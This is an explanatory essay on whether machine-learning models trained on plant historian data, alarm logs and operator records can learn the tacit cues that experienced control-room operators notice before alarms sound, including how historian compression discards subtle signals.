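# Can AI learn from plant logs what experienced operators notice before an alarm?

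## Control rooms, plant records and tacit knowledge

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations run around the clock, and a small crew of operators supervises each of them from a control room. Their screens show temperatures, pressures, flows and levels from across the site, and an alarm sounds when a reading passes a fixed limit. Experienced operators often suspect trouble before then and start checking, but they may be unable to explain to a trainee what made them suspicious. The plant's computers store years of readings, alarms and operator actions. Whether a machine-learning model could learn to detect trouble as early from those records alone is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the records contain.

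### How a control loop holds a temperature

In a simple heating process, cold water flows into a stirred tank at 20 °C, steam condensing inside a coil heats it, and warm water flows out. The target temperature for the tank, called the setpoint, is 80 °C. A controller subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint and adjusts the steam valve according to the difference, opening it if the tank is too cold and closing it if the tank is too hot. Most controllers also add up the difference over time, so that even a small error keeps the valve moving until the error is gone. The temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the control system holds at a target, and the valve position is the manipulated variable, the quantity that the system adjusts to do this. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop, and a large plant has hundreds of these loops or more.

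Engineers also set alarm limits for the temperature, say 75 and 85 °C. The control system only compares each new reading with these limits and sounds an alarm when the reading crosses one. With limits much closer to the setpoint, the alarm would sound sooner when something went wrong, but normal fluctuations would set it off so often that the crew would stop paying attention to it.

Scale can slowly build up on the coil. At a flow of one kilogram a second, and ignoring losses to the air, warming the water takes about 252 kilowatts. A clean coil that passes 6.3 kilowatts for every degree of difference between steam and water needs steam at 120 °C. If scale cuts that figure by a fifth, the same heat needs steam at 130 °C, so the controller opens the valve wider and the tank stays at 80 °C. If the coil can reach 150 °C with the valve fully open, the tank does not begin to cool until the coil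 has lost about 43 per cent of its ability to pass heat, and the low alarm does not sound until it has lost just over half.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. When a control loop works well, a fault shows up in the manipulated variable, which often has no alarm, rather than in the controlled variable, which has one. A drift is a slow departure from normal that has not yet crossed an alarm limit. A cue is anything an operator perceives that suggests a drift, whether or not an instrument measures it, for example a valve that sits higher than it did last month or a pump that sounds rough.

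Operators have plenty of time to pick up cues. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, lists their work as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and taking control actions. It adds that in heavily automated plants, operators monitor for long stretches with little to do until their role suddenly becomes critical. During those stretches they page through trend displays, adjust setpoints, occasionally switch a loop to manual and move the valve themselves, and talk by radio to colleagues out on the unit. When a reading departs from normal, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), they judge it by their knowledge of which variables drive which, by past trends, and by experience of that particular plant. That experience is harder to obtain than the other two.

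### The stored records

The word "logs" covers three records. The historian is the database that stores sensor readings, setpoints and valve positions over time. The alarm log lists when each alarm started and cleared. The audit trail is the time-stamped record of what operators did through the control system, such as changing a setpoint. Shift notes are separate from the logs and are free text in which one crew tells the next what happened and what to watch.

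Operators' notes can record problems that the instruments miss. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), which describes an AI agent for an industrial equipment system, draws on a journal in which operators wrote up incidents, investigations and corrections. One lesson from such a journal is that a status flag can read "normal" while the desiccant unit, which removes moisture, is running an abnormal cycle.

### Tacit knowledge

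Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". For example, a cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it. People usually quote the version in Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell".

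Polanyi also offered an explanation of why people struggle to put such knowledge into words. When people attend to a whole, they rely on details they are not attending to. He called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the details subsidiary. We recognise a familiar face, or the mood in it, from features we could describe only vaguely, and a doctor learns to recognise a disease at the bedside similarly. Focusing on one of the features tends to make it less useful as a clue. An operator who glances at a screen and feels that the column "isn't happy" may be relying on a dozen small readings, none of which would look odd alone.

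One of Polanyi's examples that matters for machines comes from experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at a subject and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subject soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. So people can show knowledge in what they do and still explain it incorrectly. The syllables were in plain view and a camera would have recorded them, so what a person cannot tell may still be easy to measure.

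His other example suggests the opposite. Investigators showed Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold. Fuchs hesitated, and recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of the man walking about. The photographs contained a great deal of information but lacked whatever Fuchs needed to recognise him.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge groups together three different kinds, which he distinguishes by the obstacle to putting each into words.

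Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins and Thorne (2026) retell his standard example, an early gas laser, in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Scientists who built the laser from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept one lead short, and some who copied them succeeded without knowing why the lead mattered. Similarly, a control room operator may know that a certain level gauge reads high whenever the neighbouring pump is running, but may never have mentioned it because nobody asked.

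Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. An operator who switches a sluggish valve to manual control knows by feel how far to move it and when to back off, well before the temperature responds.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people get it by living and working in that group. Collins's example is a master baker. In *The bread-making machine* (2007), Ribeiro and Collins made bread with and without a home bread-maker to test a claim that its designers had captured such a baker's tacit knowledge. Collins thinks machines can do much of the baker's work, but can't judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Crews constantly make that kind of judgement. A valve position that nobody mentions during a start-up may prompt a phone call on a quiet night, and crew members have settled among themselves what is worth a call.

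Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* disputes that the collective kind exists. It argues that Collins mistakes a logical claim about what understanding requires for a factual claim about groups, and that a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without a collective kind.

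Collins stresses that real cases mix the kinds of tacit knowledge. A patent, *Methods for tacit knowledge management and for transferring and developing tacit knowledge*, gives the example of telling from the colour of the smoke at the stack whether a process is working properly. That takes a practised eye, some facts an experienced operator could have passed on, and an agreed sense of what "properly" means. Collins sorts knowledge by why people haven't said it, not by whether a sensor recorded it. The level gauge's quirk is unspoken, but it may still appear in the historian as a simple correlation between a level and a pump.

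### Can examples stand in for rules?

The optimistic view is that a model could learn what operators notice without anyone interviewing them, if it were trained on years of plant readings and records of what happened next. People can do many tasks whose rules they cannot write down, which Autor (2024), a labour economist, discusses as Polanyi's paradox in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. Computers could not do these tasks while programmers had to specify every step. Machine learning models learn from examples instead, and Autor calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge".

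Autor's essay is about the labour market and uses everyday examples, such as a watch that checks whether its wearer has fallen, but the history of driverless cars supports his argument. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that no one can set out as explicit instructions. Collins, on different grounds, also argued that they never would. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so Dreyfus's argument failed for driving. Operators' inability to put what they know into words is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot learn it.

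But a driverless car's cameras record the same road that a driver watches. A plant historian stores readings from instruments that engineers mostly installed for control, while an operator can also hear and smell the plant and talk to colleagues in person or by radio. This difference supports the sceptical view that a record of the work is not the same as the knowledge that guided it.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn which papers to take seriously mainly by talking in small closed groups, and that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have no access to this talk. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it competently, but the physicists chose not to follow it up, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the journal or the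 author. Collins and Thorne say that some of what passes in speech reaches the written record, but only later, as the science develops. They concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria from text alone, and that one able to follow speech might eventually learn from the talk if its exposure were structured somewhat like an apprenticeship.

Control room operators have plenty of such talk at handover and over the radio. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) used the electronic log of an accelerator's control room and found that it left out most machine data and the exchanges between people. A process plant's historian would supply the machine data, but the usual logs don't record the exchanges. Maintenance records are also incomplete. According to *Plant Memory* (2026), a typical export shows which parts went to which job and what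 they cost, but rarely why the equipment failed or what actually fixed it.

Plant records may still capture some of the missing knowledge. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) describe NotCo, a food company whose AI system proposed a plant-based milk containing dill. The system had extensive ingredient data but missed something anyone in the kitchen took for granted, that dill would turn the milk green. NotCo then had chefs taste and correct the recipes and fed their judgements back into the system. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that people pass some of their tacit knowledge to machines through choices, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. An operator's setpoint change is one such choice. The audit trail records the change but usually not what prompted it, so a plant has only some of what NotCo's chefs provided.

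A model still shouldn't have to relearn what people have already written down. An article in *Communications of the ACM* calls such relearning "quixotic at best" and compares it to joining a company, refusing all advice about its procedures, and insisting on learning them by watching. That seems right. If the operating manual gives the normal valve position, a programmer can write the check in an afternoon, whereas cases that no manual covers are hard.

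### Three questions in place of one

Stated in general terms, the two positions could argue for ever. For any particular cue the dispute comes down to narrower questions.

Even a better model can't learn a cue that left no trace in the logs. The fouled coil left one because the historian stores the valve position. The rough-sounding pump may have left none if it has no vibration sensor, or only indirect evidence, such as a slightly lower flow or an entry in the audit trail when the operator switched to the spare.

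A model may not be able to learn the cue from that trace alone, because different causes can produce the same change. In the tank example, the coil has to run at 130 °C when the water arrives at 5 °C in winter instead of 20 °C, and also when scale has reduced the coil's ability to transfer heat by a fifth. Both changes open the steam valve. A model that also has the feed temperature can tell them apart. Without that reading, or another that separates the two, it will tend either to raise an alert in every cold spell or to mistake early fouling for the effect of cold weather. Serious faults are also rare, so there may be very few examples to learn from.

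It is difficult to show that a model has learned what experienced operators notice before an alarm. A detector is a model that scores plant data for abnormality and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The natural measure of its value is lead time, the interval between its alert and the first conventional alarm. An operator's lead time starts at their first suspicion, which can be dated only if they wrote it down or acted on it. Lead time can also mislead, because a detector that raises an alert every day will have raised one before every fault. Even a useful early warning might come from a pattern that no operator has ever used, in which case it would be poor evidence that the model had learned what the operators know.

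## What experienced operators notice before an alarm sounds

Researchers who sat with nuclear operators in the 1990s found that monitoring a plant during a quiet shift takes more than vigilance, the psychologists' term for staying alert for a rare signal while almost nothing happens. Engineers could imitate vigilance by building a more sensitive detector, but that would not capture the rest of the operators' skill.

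### Deciding which oddity to pursue

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, studied how operators monitor two nuclear plants during normal running. Roth says in a talk, *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, that both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room made up almost entirely of hard-wired gauges, and the other had a newer room with slightly more computer equipment. According to *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours, looking for both established practices and unwritten tricks.

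Many things looked slightly unusual at any one time. The operators' main difficulty was working out which of them deserved attention, rather than spotting a faint sign on an otherwise quiet panel.

Suppose an operator looks over 300 readings an hour, and one in a hundred looks odd for a harmless reason, such as a sticking gauge or a pump out for maintenance. That makes 36 harmless oddities in a twelve-hour shift. If a real drift begins once in sixty shifts, the operator has to pass over more than two thousand harmless oddities for each real one. An operator who investigated them all would have no time for other work, and a detector tuned only for sensitivity would flag every one.

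Operators at both plants made monitoring easier by reducing meaningless changes on the panels, making important information stand out, creating information the designers had not provided, and using the interface to do some of the mental work. For example, an operator waiting for a tank to fill might set a temporary alarm just below the level he wants and do something else until it sounds. Roth calls this "finishing the design". The team concluded that monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to vigilance, because operators use their knowledge of the plant and its current state to decide what to look for.

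Both of these control rooms relied mainly on hard-wired instruments, so the researchers then watched eleven operators for about 88 hours at a newer plant with more automation and computer-based displays. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, report that operators there used many of the same strategies, but in most cases carried them out through different behaviour. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* adds that they also managed their own workload so that they could always keep up with monitoring. They needed to know more about the interface than operators in the older rooms did. Operators have to add flexibility to a hard-wired panel because it always shows the same things, whereas a computer system can show far too many things and they have to narrow it down to what suits the moment.

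If the same judgement leads to different button presses in different control rooms, a model trained on the presses at one plant will learn that plant's screen layout along with its crew's judgement.

*Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) shows more clearly what the noise consists of. The researchers followed five crews at a 1,350-megawatt nuclear plant in Brazil for about 24 hours in all. They put three video cameras in the control room and recorders in the operators' pockets. Four analysts each kept a list of events, then merged their lists. The team chose a planned shutdown and start-up because operators are busier then, so the noise was probably worse than on an ordinary night.

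Shortly after the reactor shut down, instrument tests filled the control room with nuisance alarms because the alarm system did not account for the plant's state. The same signals fed the automation and blocked important equipment. Although the plant's senior operators had more than ten years' experience, the reactor operator said the crew didn't know whether the stoppages came from the test "or because of a real problem at the plant".

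During the start-up, one of the signals that limit the reactor began to oscillate, and the operator stopped raising the power. He phoned an instrument technician, who recognised the pattern. Small variations at very low feedwater flow can produce false values, so the technician suggested raising the power by 5 per cent to get the flow out of that range. Everyone in the room could see the oscillation, but the technician on the phone had the knowledge that made it look harmless.

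Much of an operator's skill in these studies therefore lies in knowing what to ignore. A computer can compare thousands of readings, but to ignore the right ones it needs the facts that explain them. Some of those facts, such as that a technician is running a test, may not appear in any reading.

### Acting on a cue without being able to name it

In the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, researchers watched operators handle faults in a full-scale training simulator. During several of the faults, one operator walked over to the reactor panels, and the researchers couldn't work out how he knew to check there. When they asked what prompted such moves, the operators gave only vague answers.

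The operator's apparent intuition must have been a response to something that was also available to the researchers, because the fault was simulated and they were standing in the same room. His actions were better evidence of what he knew than his words, as with the people in Polanyi's experiment who learned to expect the electric shock. Recording each time he moved, and what had just changed in the room, would have been a better way to identify the cue than interviewing him for longer.

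The paper-maker Jim Patterson gave a similar account of himself to the historian Stefan Krebs. For *Memories of a Dying Industry* (2017), Krebs twice visited Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire, where a small team still makes paper on a machine from 1902. He watched the team at work, interviewed Patterson and two other paper-makers in depth, and drew on handbooks, oral histories and filmed interviews with former workers. Patterson used to read books on the night shift. While reading, he would feel the paper as it wound onto the reel, walk round to a thin spot and adjust the air feed. One night the foreman caught him and remarked that he had never taken his eyes off the page. Patterson later said he didn't know how he did it.

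We know Patterson used touch, because his hand was on the paper, but he could not describe how he got from the feel of it to the right adjustment.

### Touch, sound and smell

A paper machine of this kind spreads wet pulp on a moving wire mesh, sucks water out of it, dries the sheet over steam-heated cylinders and winds it onto a reel. At Frogmore, workers reached in between the hot cylinders to feel whether the sheet was drying at the right rate, because overdried paper turns brittle. At the reel they felt for a "rope", the ridged pattern that forms when part of the sheet is too thin. They also listened to the suction boxes, which grow louder when the pulp gets wetter. Another of the three, Steve Fuller, said workers had to trace any small change in that noise to its source.

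Krebs borrows a distinction between listening for whether something is wrong (monitory listening) and listening for what is wrong (diagnostic listening). At the mill the two often overlapped. The best example is the dry line, the place on the mesh where the glossy wet pulp turns dull as the fibres break through the water. The line moves forward when more pulp arrives or when the same weight of pulp carries more water, for instance because someone has over-refined it. Patterson said the two causes look the same but sound different.

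In the invented example of the heated tank, cold feed water and a scaled-up coil both opened the steam valve, and only another reading could show which was responsible. At Frogmore, that other reading was a sound. A camera trained on the dry line would have recorded the movement without showing its cause. A camera and a microphone together might have identified it.

Patterson also describes a mill manager who walked into the machine house and told him that a particular bearing, one of about 200 on the machine, had failed. They checked it with a strobe light and found it damaged. The manager was "notoriously deaf", and Patterson thinks he was picking up vibration, which large plants now routinely measure with instruments to monitor their bearings.

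Workers learned all this slowly and with little explanation. The British paper trade had no formal apprenticeship, so newcomers watched senior colleagues and copied them, and Fuller estimated that training the senses took seven to ten years. Some of the knowledge could have been explained. Trade handbooks describe the sound of an overworked suction box, and crews competing for production bonuses sometimes kept what they knew from one another. A manager could have obtained that part by asking or by changing the bonus scheme.

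Operators in chemical plants use similar cues. For *Handling the unexpected*, Nilsson (1998) observed and informally interviewed operators at Chemitech, a factory in the Swedish village of Perstorp that made liquid chemicals in batches. Sixteen operators on three shifts ran nine reactor systems, of which two were fully automated, two were partly automated and the rest were manual. Many of the reactions gave off heat and needed close supervision. Operators looked into the reactor through a small window, listened to the flow in the pipes and felt a pipe's temperature while they adjusted a valve. To cool a batch by lowering the pressure, an operator would turn the valve while listening to the reactor and glancing between the temperature and pressure meters. Some of this knowledge was written down, on a sticky note at each reactor that listed approximate valve settings. Both novices and experienced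 operators used these notes.

The Chemitech operators anticipated some problems without any special perception, by considering the temperature and supply of cooling water before they started a batch. The factory took this water from a creek, so it was warmer in summer, and the amount available depended on which other reactors were running. On hot days the operators sometimes prepared a "vacuum reserve", an adjacent vessel that could quickly lower the pressure in the reactor if something went wrong. The written instructions did not mention it. Operators prepared the reserve before any readings had drifted, so a detector that responds only to abnormal readings can't anticipate trouble that early. A model could in principle learn the same precaution from the weather, the water temperature and the production schedule.

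Field operators at nuclear plants walk through the plant every day to look for anything abnormal, according to *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025). In one event that Carvalho and colleagues recorded, a field operator on his rounds saw an auxiliary tank leaking during reactor startup and phoned the control room. A low level in that tank could have triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. The tank had no alarm window in the control room, and the only indication of its level was a strip chart on an auxiliary panel. The leak was visible on that chart too, but in the transcript the control room crew turn to it after the field operator's call.

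### From the shop floor to the screen

Most operators now spend their shifts in front of screens, and researchers disagree about what has happened to the knowledge operators used to gain through physical work. According to the Los Angeles Times' review *In the Age of the Smart Machine by Shoshana Zuboff* (1988), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff spent five years studying workplaces that were adopting computers, including paper mills with sensor monitoring. She writes that a manual worker's knowledge "accrues to the sentient body in the course of its activity". In her account, operators who move to a control room have to give up this knowledge and acquire what she calls intellective skills. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, lists these skills as abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. He also describes her point that information technology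 both automates work and records data about it, which an organisation can then learn from. A plant historian is an example of such a record.

The Swedish researcher Perby also studied automation in pulp production but interpreted it differently from Zuboff. According to Nilsson, who contrasts the two, Perby holds that control room skill grows out of manual skill, and that the difficulties Zuboff saw belong to the period just after automation. In the long run, operators learn to work from screens by re-establishing contact with the physical plant, until they can "see through" the display to what is happening on the factory floor. In particular, they have to distinguish real disturbances from wrong values on the screen caused by hardware faults.

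How much a model can learn from logs depends heavily on whether Zuboff or Perby is right. If Zuboff is right, a modern operator reasons from much the same numbers that the historian stores, so the logs give a model most of the information the operator has. But operators may, as Perby holds, interpret those numbers using knowledge that the numbers do not contain, including which of them to disbelieve.

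Nilsson's early interviews and observations fitted Perby's view. But Chemitech was a favourable place to find support for it, because operators rotated every three weeks between automated and manual reactors and had to be ready to take over by hand if the power or compressed air failed. People who regularly turn the valves themselves will stay familiar with the plant. A refinery operator who has spent fifteen years at a console might give different answers.

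The Frogmore paper-makers told Krebs about two machine start-ups. In 1985, Steve Fuller helped to start up a large newsprint machine in South Africa that had the latest controls. He had watched it being built, knew where nearly every pump and motor was, and used the instruments as an extension of his own senses. Jim Patterson described another start-up crew, who had trained only on a computer. One night a ridge formed in the wire mesh. The crew could see on the control screen that a thin spot was developing, but they did not recognise it and stayed in the control room with the manual. An experienced paper-maker came in with the day shift, shut the machine down and replaced the mesh.

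Patterson told the story to show what the crew lacked, and it supports Perby on that point. But it is more encouraging about machines, because the thin spot had been measured and was on the screen, and only the interpretation was missing. A model trained on records of earlier ridges, labeled with what each turned out to be, would at least have had the right material to learn from.

*Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception* (Böhle, Milkau and Rose, 1992) explains how such perception works by distinguishing two ways of acting. In objectifying action, a person stands back from a thing, collects exact information about it and reasons from that. In subjectifying action, the person uses several senses at once, treats feeling as a source of information, and works with the machine in a kind of dialogue, where each step depends on how the material responded to the last. Böhle and his colleagues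 think both produce real knowledge and neither can replace the other. One skilled worker told them that a gauge was only important for confirming what he had already felt with his hands.

They also mention other people's reports that skilled workers in highly automated plants have, or need, a "sixth sense" for what the instruments are about to show or will never show. The chapter's own evidence comes from machine tool workers, who stand next to the metal they are cutting, whereas a control room operator may be hundreds of metres from the process.

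The group also studied process plants. Böhle and Rose (1992) devote a long chapter of *Technik und Erfahrung* to the work of plant operators. They treat subjectifying action as an important competence for controlling a process in practice, and experience-guided work as indispensable for monitoring highly automated systems. *Hightech-Gespür* (roughly "a feel for high technology"), by Bauer, Böhle and colleagues (2005), presents the results of a pilot scheme that brought the idea into vocational training in the chemical industry. Böckler Impuls' *Chemieindustrie* (2021) reports on a more recent investigation, which found that feel, intuition and the perception of sounds and smells still mattered in heavily digitalised chemical production. Böckler Impuls is the newsletter of a trade-union foundation with an interest in the future of skilled work, but the finding agrees with what Nilsson saw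 in Perstorp.

Böhle and Milkau's conclusion about artificial intelligence goes beyond their evidence. In *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge*, they argue that workers "experience" a machine's qualities rather than register them as a measuring device would, and they see this as a sign of AI's limits. They may well be right about how the work feels. But a vibration monitor would still have detected the fault in the deaf manager's bearing, even though he presumably did not experience it as a vibration spectrum.

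### The reported cues compared

The table lists the main cues from these studies. The fourth column classifies them using Collins's division into things people have simply not said (relational), skill held in the body (somatic) and judgement that belongs to a group (collective). None of the studies uses this division, so the classification is open to argument. Several cues mix more than one kind.

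| What the operator perceives | Sense | Does an instrument measure it? | Kind of tacit knowledge | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One odd reading worth pursuing among many harmless ones | Sight | Yes | Partly collective: a crew's sense of what is worth pursuing | Mumaw and colleagues |
| A signal oscillating at very low feedwater flow | Sight | Yes, but the value may be false | Relational: the technician could explain it | Carvalho and colleagues |
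| An auxiliary tank leaking | Sight, on the plant floor | Yes, on one strip chart without an alarm | Hardly tacit at all | Carvalho and colleagues |
| Suction boxes growing louder as the pulp gets wetter | Hearing | Not directly on the old machine | Somatic, though handbooks describe the sign | Krebs |
| The dry line moving | Sight, then hearing to find the cause | Not on the old machine | Somatic | Krebs |
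| Paper too wet or too dry | Touch | Yes, on newer enclosed machines | Somatic | Krebs |
| A thin spot in the sheet | Touch | Yes, on a newer machine's control screen | Somatic | Krebs |
| A failing bearing | Hearing or vibration | Yes, on large modern plants | Somatic | Krebs |
| Flow in a pipe, or its warmth | Hearing and touch | Partly: meters show the reactor's temperature and pressure | Somatic | Nilsson |
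| Too little cooling water for the next batch | No single sense: season, weather, other reactors in use | It could be, from water temperature and schedules | Relational, and collective in judging when to take extra care | Nilsson |
| A value on the screen that does not fit the plant | Sight, with memory of the plant | Yes, wrongly | Relational and somatic | Nilsson, on Perby |
| Unusual sounds and smells in a chemical plant | Hearing and smell | Depends on the plant | Somatic | Böckler Impuls |

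The cues that seem most mysterious, such as those people feel in their hands or hear through a din, are often physical quantities that people have since learned to measure. The first row may be the hardest for a computer, although it looks the easiest because every reading is already there. To pick the right oddity, an operator needs to know about the other readings, the work in progress and what the crew expects. Which of these cues leave a usable trace in a plant's logs depends on how that plant records its data.

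### How often are the operators right?

The field studies give good reason to believe that experienced operators sometimes notice trouble early, but very little idea of how often. Their aim was to describe how people work, and they report strategies, practices and stories. To check the usual claim that experienced operators sense trouble early and are generally right, someone would have to count the suspicions that proved correct, the suspicions that came to nothing and the faults that nobody suspected, and time each correct suspicion against the first alarm.

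The strobe light confirmed the manager's diagnosis of the bearing, which makes it one of the few cases with an independent check. But Patterson told the story long afterwards, and he told it because the manager was right. If the manager had also announced a dozen failures that turned out to be nothing, people would have had little reason to remember them. Suppose a paper-maker investigates a hundred changes in noise over a year, finds five real faults and misses five others. He is right one time in twenty and catches half the faults. Another paper-maker finds the same five faults with six checks and misses none. Both would have the same five stories to tell, so the stories can't show how often either was right or how many faults he missed.

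Fuller's remark that every small change in the noise had to be investigated suggests that fruitless checks were common. A low hit rate is acceptable when the person who suspects a problem can check it with a minute's walk down the machine. An on-screen alert that sends someone else out into a refinery at three in the morning takes more effort to check, so operators might not tolerate a model that only matched the paper-makers' hit rate.

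People may also exaggerate figures when they recall them. The mill had instruments for testing paper away from the machine, but one speaker recalled that by the time a result came back, "you had made 10 to 15 tons of rubbish". This is about the only figure in Krebs for how much sooner workers could judge the paper by their senses. Frogmore made about 3,000 tons a year in its last commercial years, or roughly eight tons a day, so if the figure is right for that mill, the test took more than a day. The speaker may have been thinking of a bigger mill, or the figure may have been exaggerated. Krebs notes that the filmed interviews celebrate craft traditions in a way that disguises serious safety problems and a lack of solidarity between crews. People whose trade has almost disappeared are valuable witnesses to how they worked, but they are unlikely to dwell on what they missed.

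The clearest missed warnings in these studies are the wire ridge and the leaking tank. The ridge is weak evidence about the limits of experience, because the crew who failed to recognise it were beginners, and the veteran who tells the story thought they hardly counted as paper-makers. The tank is a better test. The control room had experienced people in it and a chart showed the falling level, yet the warning came from outside the room. The operators were starting up a nuclear reactor at the time, and experience evidently does not help much when nobody has time to look at the chart.

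Operators are less sure of their abilities than the stories suggest. When Nilsson asked eleven of the sixteen operators at Chemitech what they needed to know better, eight mentioned the correct actions in an emergency and five mentioned handling smaller disturbances. Responding to a problem is a different skill from noticing one, but these answers still give some reason to doubt that operators always know what the plant is doing.

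Longer observation of the same kind would not easily fill the gap. The two rounds of fieldwork by Mumaw, Vicente and their colleagues total about 290 hours, or twelve days of continuous running. If a drift worth catching begins once a month, an observer would probably not see one in that time. Simulators can produce faults on demand, but the operators in them know that something will go wrong, which removes the hardest part of the job that the nuclear studies described. Böhle and Milkau complained that relatively few systematic investigations of this kind of skill existed.

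For a fair measurement, operators would need to spend months recording each suspicion as it arose, before anyone knew whether it was justified. Without such a record, there is no human hit rate or lead time to compare with a model's. These studies therefore do not provide the lead time needed to support a developer's claim that a detector gives warning "as early as an experienced operator".

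## What the plant records and what those records can reveal

Instruments measure many of the cues in the table above, but the readings pass through several filters before they reach a training set. Engineers designed these filters to save storage space and network capacity. The filters leave slow trends almost intact but often remove fast or faint changes.

### From the sensor to the archive

*Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, describes a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year, including operator actions. If its historian also recorded every signal every ten seconds, it would add about 25 billion readings a year. Few plants want to pay to store that much data, or to wait for a chart of last year's temperatures to load from it.

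Bregenzer (2023), in *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance*, describes how a reading reaches the PI historian, which his employer AVEVA makes. The software first scans the instrument at a fixed interval. In one set of example settings, it scans pressures and valve openings every 5 seconds, temperatures and vibration levels every 10 seconds, and machine speeds every 30 seconds.

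A pump running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns 500 times between two scans ten seconds apart. Capturing vibration at that frequency would take more than 100 readings a second, so the historian can store at best an overall vibration level calculated by the sensor's electronics. The finer pattern that might let a specialist recognise a worn bearing is lost before any compression begins.

The next filter, a deadband, passes on a reading only if it differs from the last one passed on by more than a set amount (0.5 °C for temperature in the example settings) or if ten minutes have gone by.

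Before storing anything, the historian usually applies another test, called swinging-door compression, which Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) explain in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*. The historian places one pivot a fixed distance, say 1 °C, above the last stored reading and another the same distance below it. A line runs forward in time from each pivot, like a door on a hinge. As new readings arrive, the doors swing outward just far enough to keep every reading between them, and they never swing back. While the doors point towards each other, a single straight line can pass within 1 °C of all the readings since the last stored one. Once they open past parallel, no such line exists, so the historian stores the reading before the latest one and starts again from there. Anyone who later retrieves the data gets the stored readings joined by straight lines.

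Suppose a temperature wobbles by 0.2 °C either side of 80 °C, then by 0.4 °C because a valve has begun to stick. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, has quadrupled. With the example settings, the doors never open past parallel in either case, so the historian stores only the one reading it must keep every eight hours, about one in 2,880. The archive therefore shows an almost level line before and after the change.

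Bregenzer recommends choosing the settings by the precision of the instrument. The temperature transmitters in his example have a calibration tolerance of 1 °C, so the swinging-door algorithm discards smaller changes. That is reasonable for recording the temperature itself, but changes matter more for spotting early signs of trouble, and a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high can still register a change of a tenth of a degree.

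Other historians work similarly. GE Vernova's *About Collector and Archive Compression* describes one filter where the software collects the data and another at the archive. According to AVEVA's *Benefits of the Swinging Door Deadband* (2025), the swinging door method suits readings that rise and fall steadily, such as a tank level, but may not suit a noisy signal that constantly fluctuates around one value. A well-controlled temperature is this kind of signal.

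Averaging can remove still more detail when an engineer extracts the data. If one ten-second reading jumps by 6 °C, the average for that minute rises by 1 °C and the average for the hour by less than 0.02 °C. In *Data Quality Over Quantity*, Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) warn against retrieving every signal with the same settings. For example, a weekly laboratory result retrieved hourly becomes 168 identical readings. They add that the control system may already have smoothed or clipped a signal whose name suggests a raw measurement. An engineer who has averaged too heavily can extract the data again, but cannot recover readings that the historian discarded.

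### How much harm compression does

Thornhill and colleagues took three flow signals that BP had sampled every ten seconds for nearly three hours, and compressed each tenfold. One signal oscillated about once every 20 readings. The straight segments that replaced it were on average longer than half a cycle, so they missed some of the swings. Another signal was mostly random, and compression removed much of its randomness. The third came from a loop with a sticking valve, where the flow held steady for a while and then jumped. Compression preserved this signal well because its shape was simple. It also reduced the variance and slightly shifted the mean of the signals.

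Discarding readings can also create apparent faults. Engineers sometimes look for sticking valves by testing a signal for non-linear behaviour. When the historian kept only one reading in four, the test classed two of the three signals as non-linear, although both were originally linear. A maintenance crew might then have spent a day inspecting valves that worked.

Under the team's rule, analysts may use data, with caution, up to a compression factor of three, meaning that the archive keeps at least one reading in three. In an industrial archive from Celanese Canada, only five of the 21 signals met this limit, and the most compressed had a factor of 93.8.

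Bregenzer, writing for people who run historians, suggests a minimum compression factor of three. He checks that the stored line stays within the instrument's precision of the original, as it always did in his refinery study. Thornhill and colleagues check whether compression preserves the data's variance, oscillation and randomness. An archive can pass Bregenzer's check and fail theirs, so the data may not be fit for training a detector even if the plant's operators say that compression loses nothing important.

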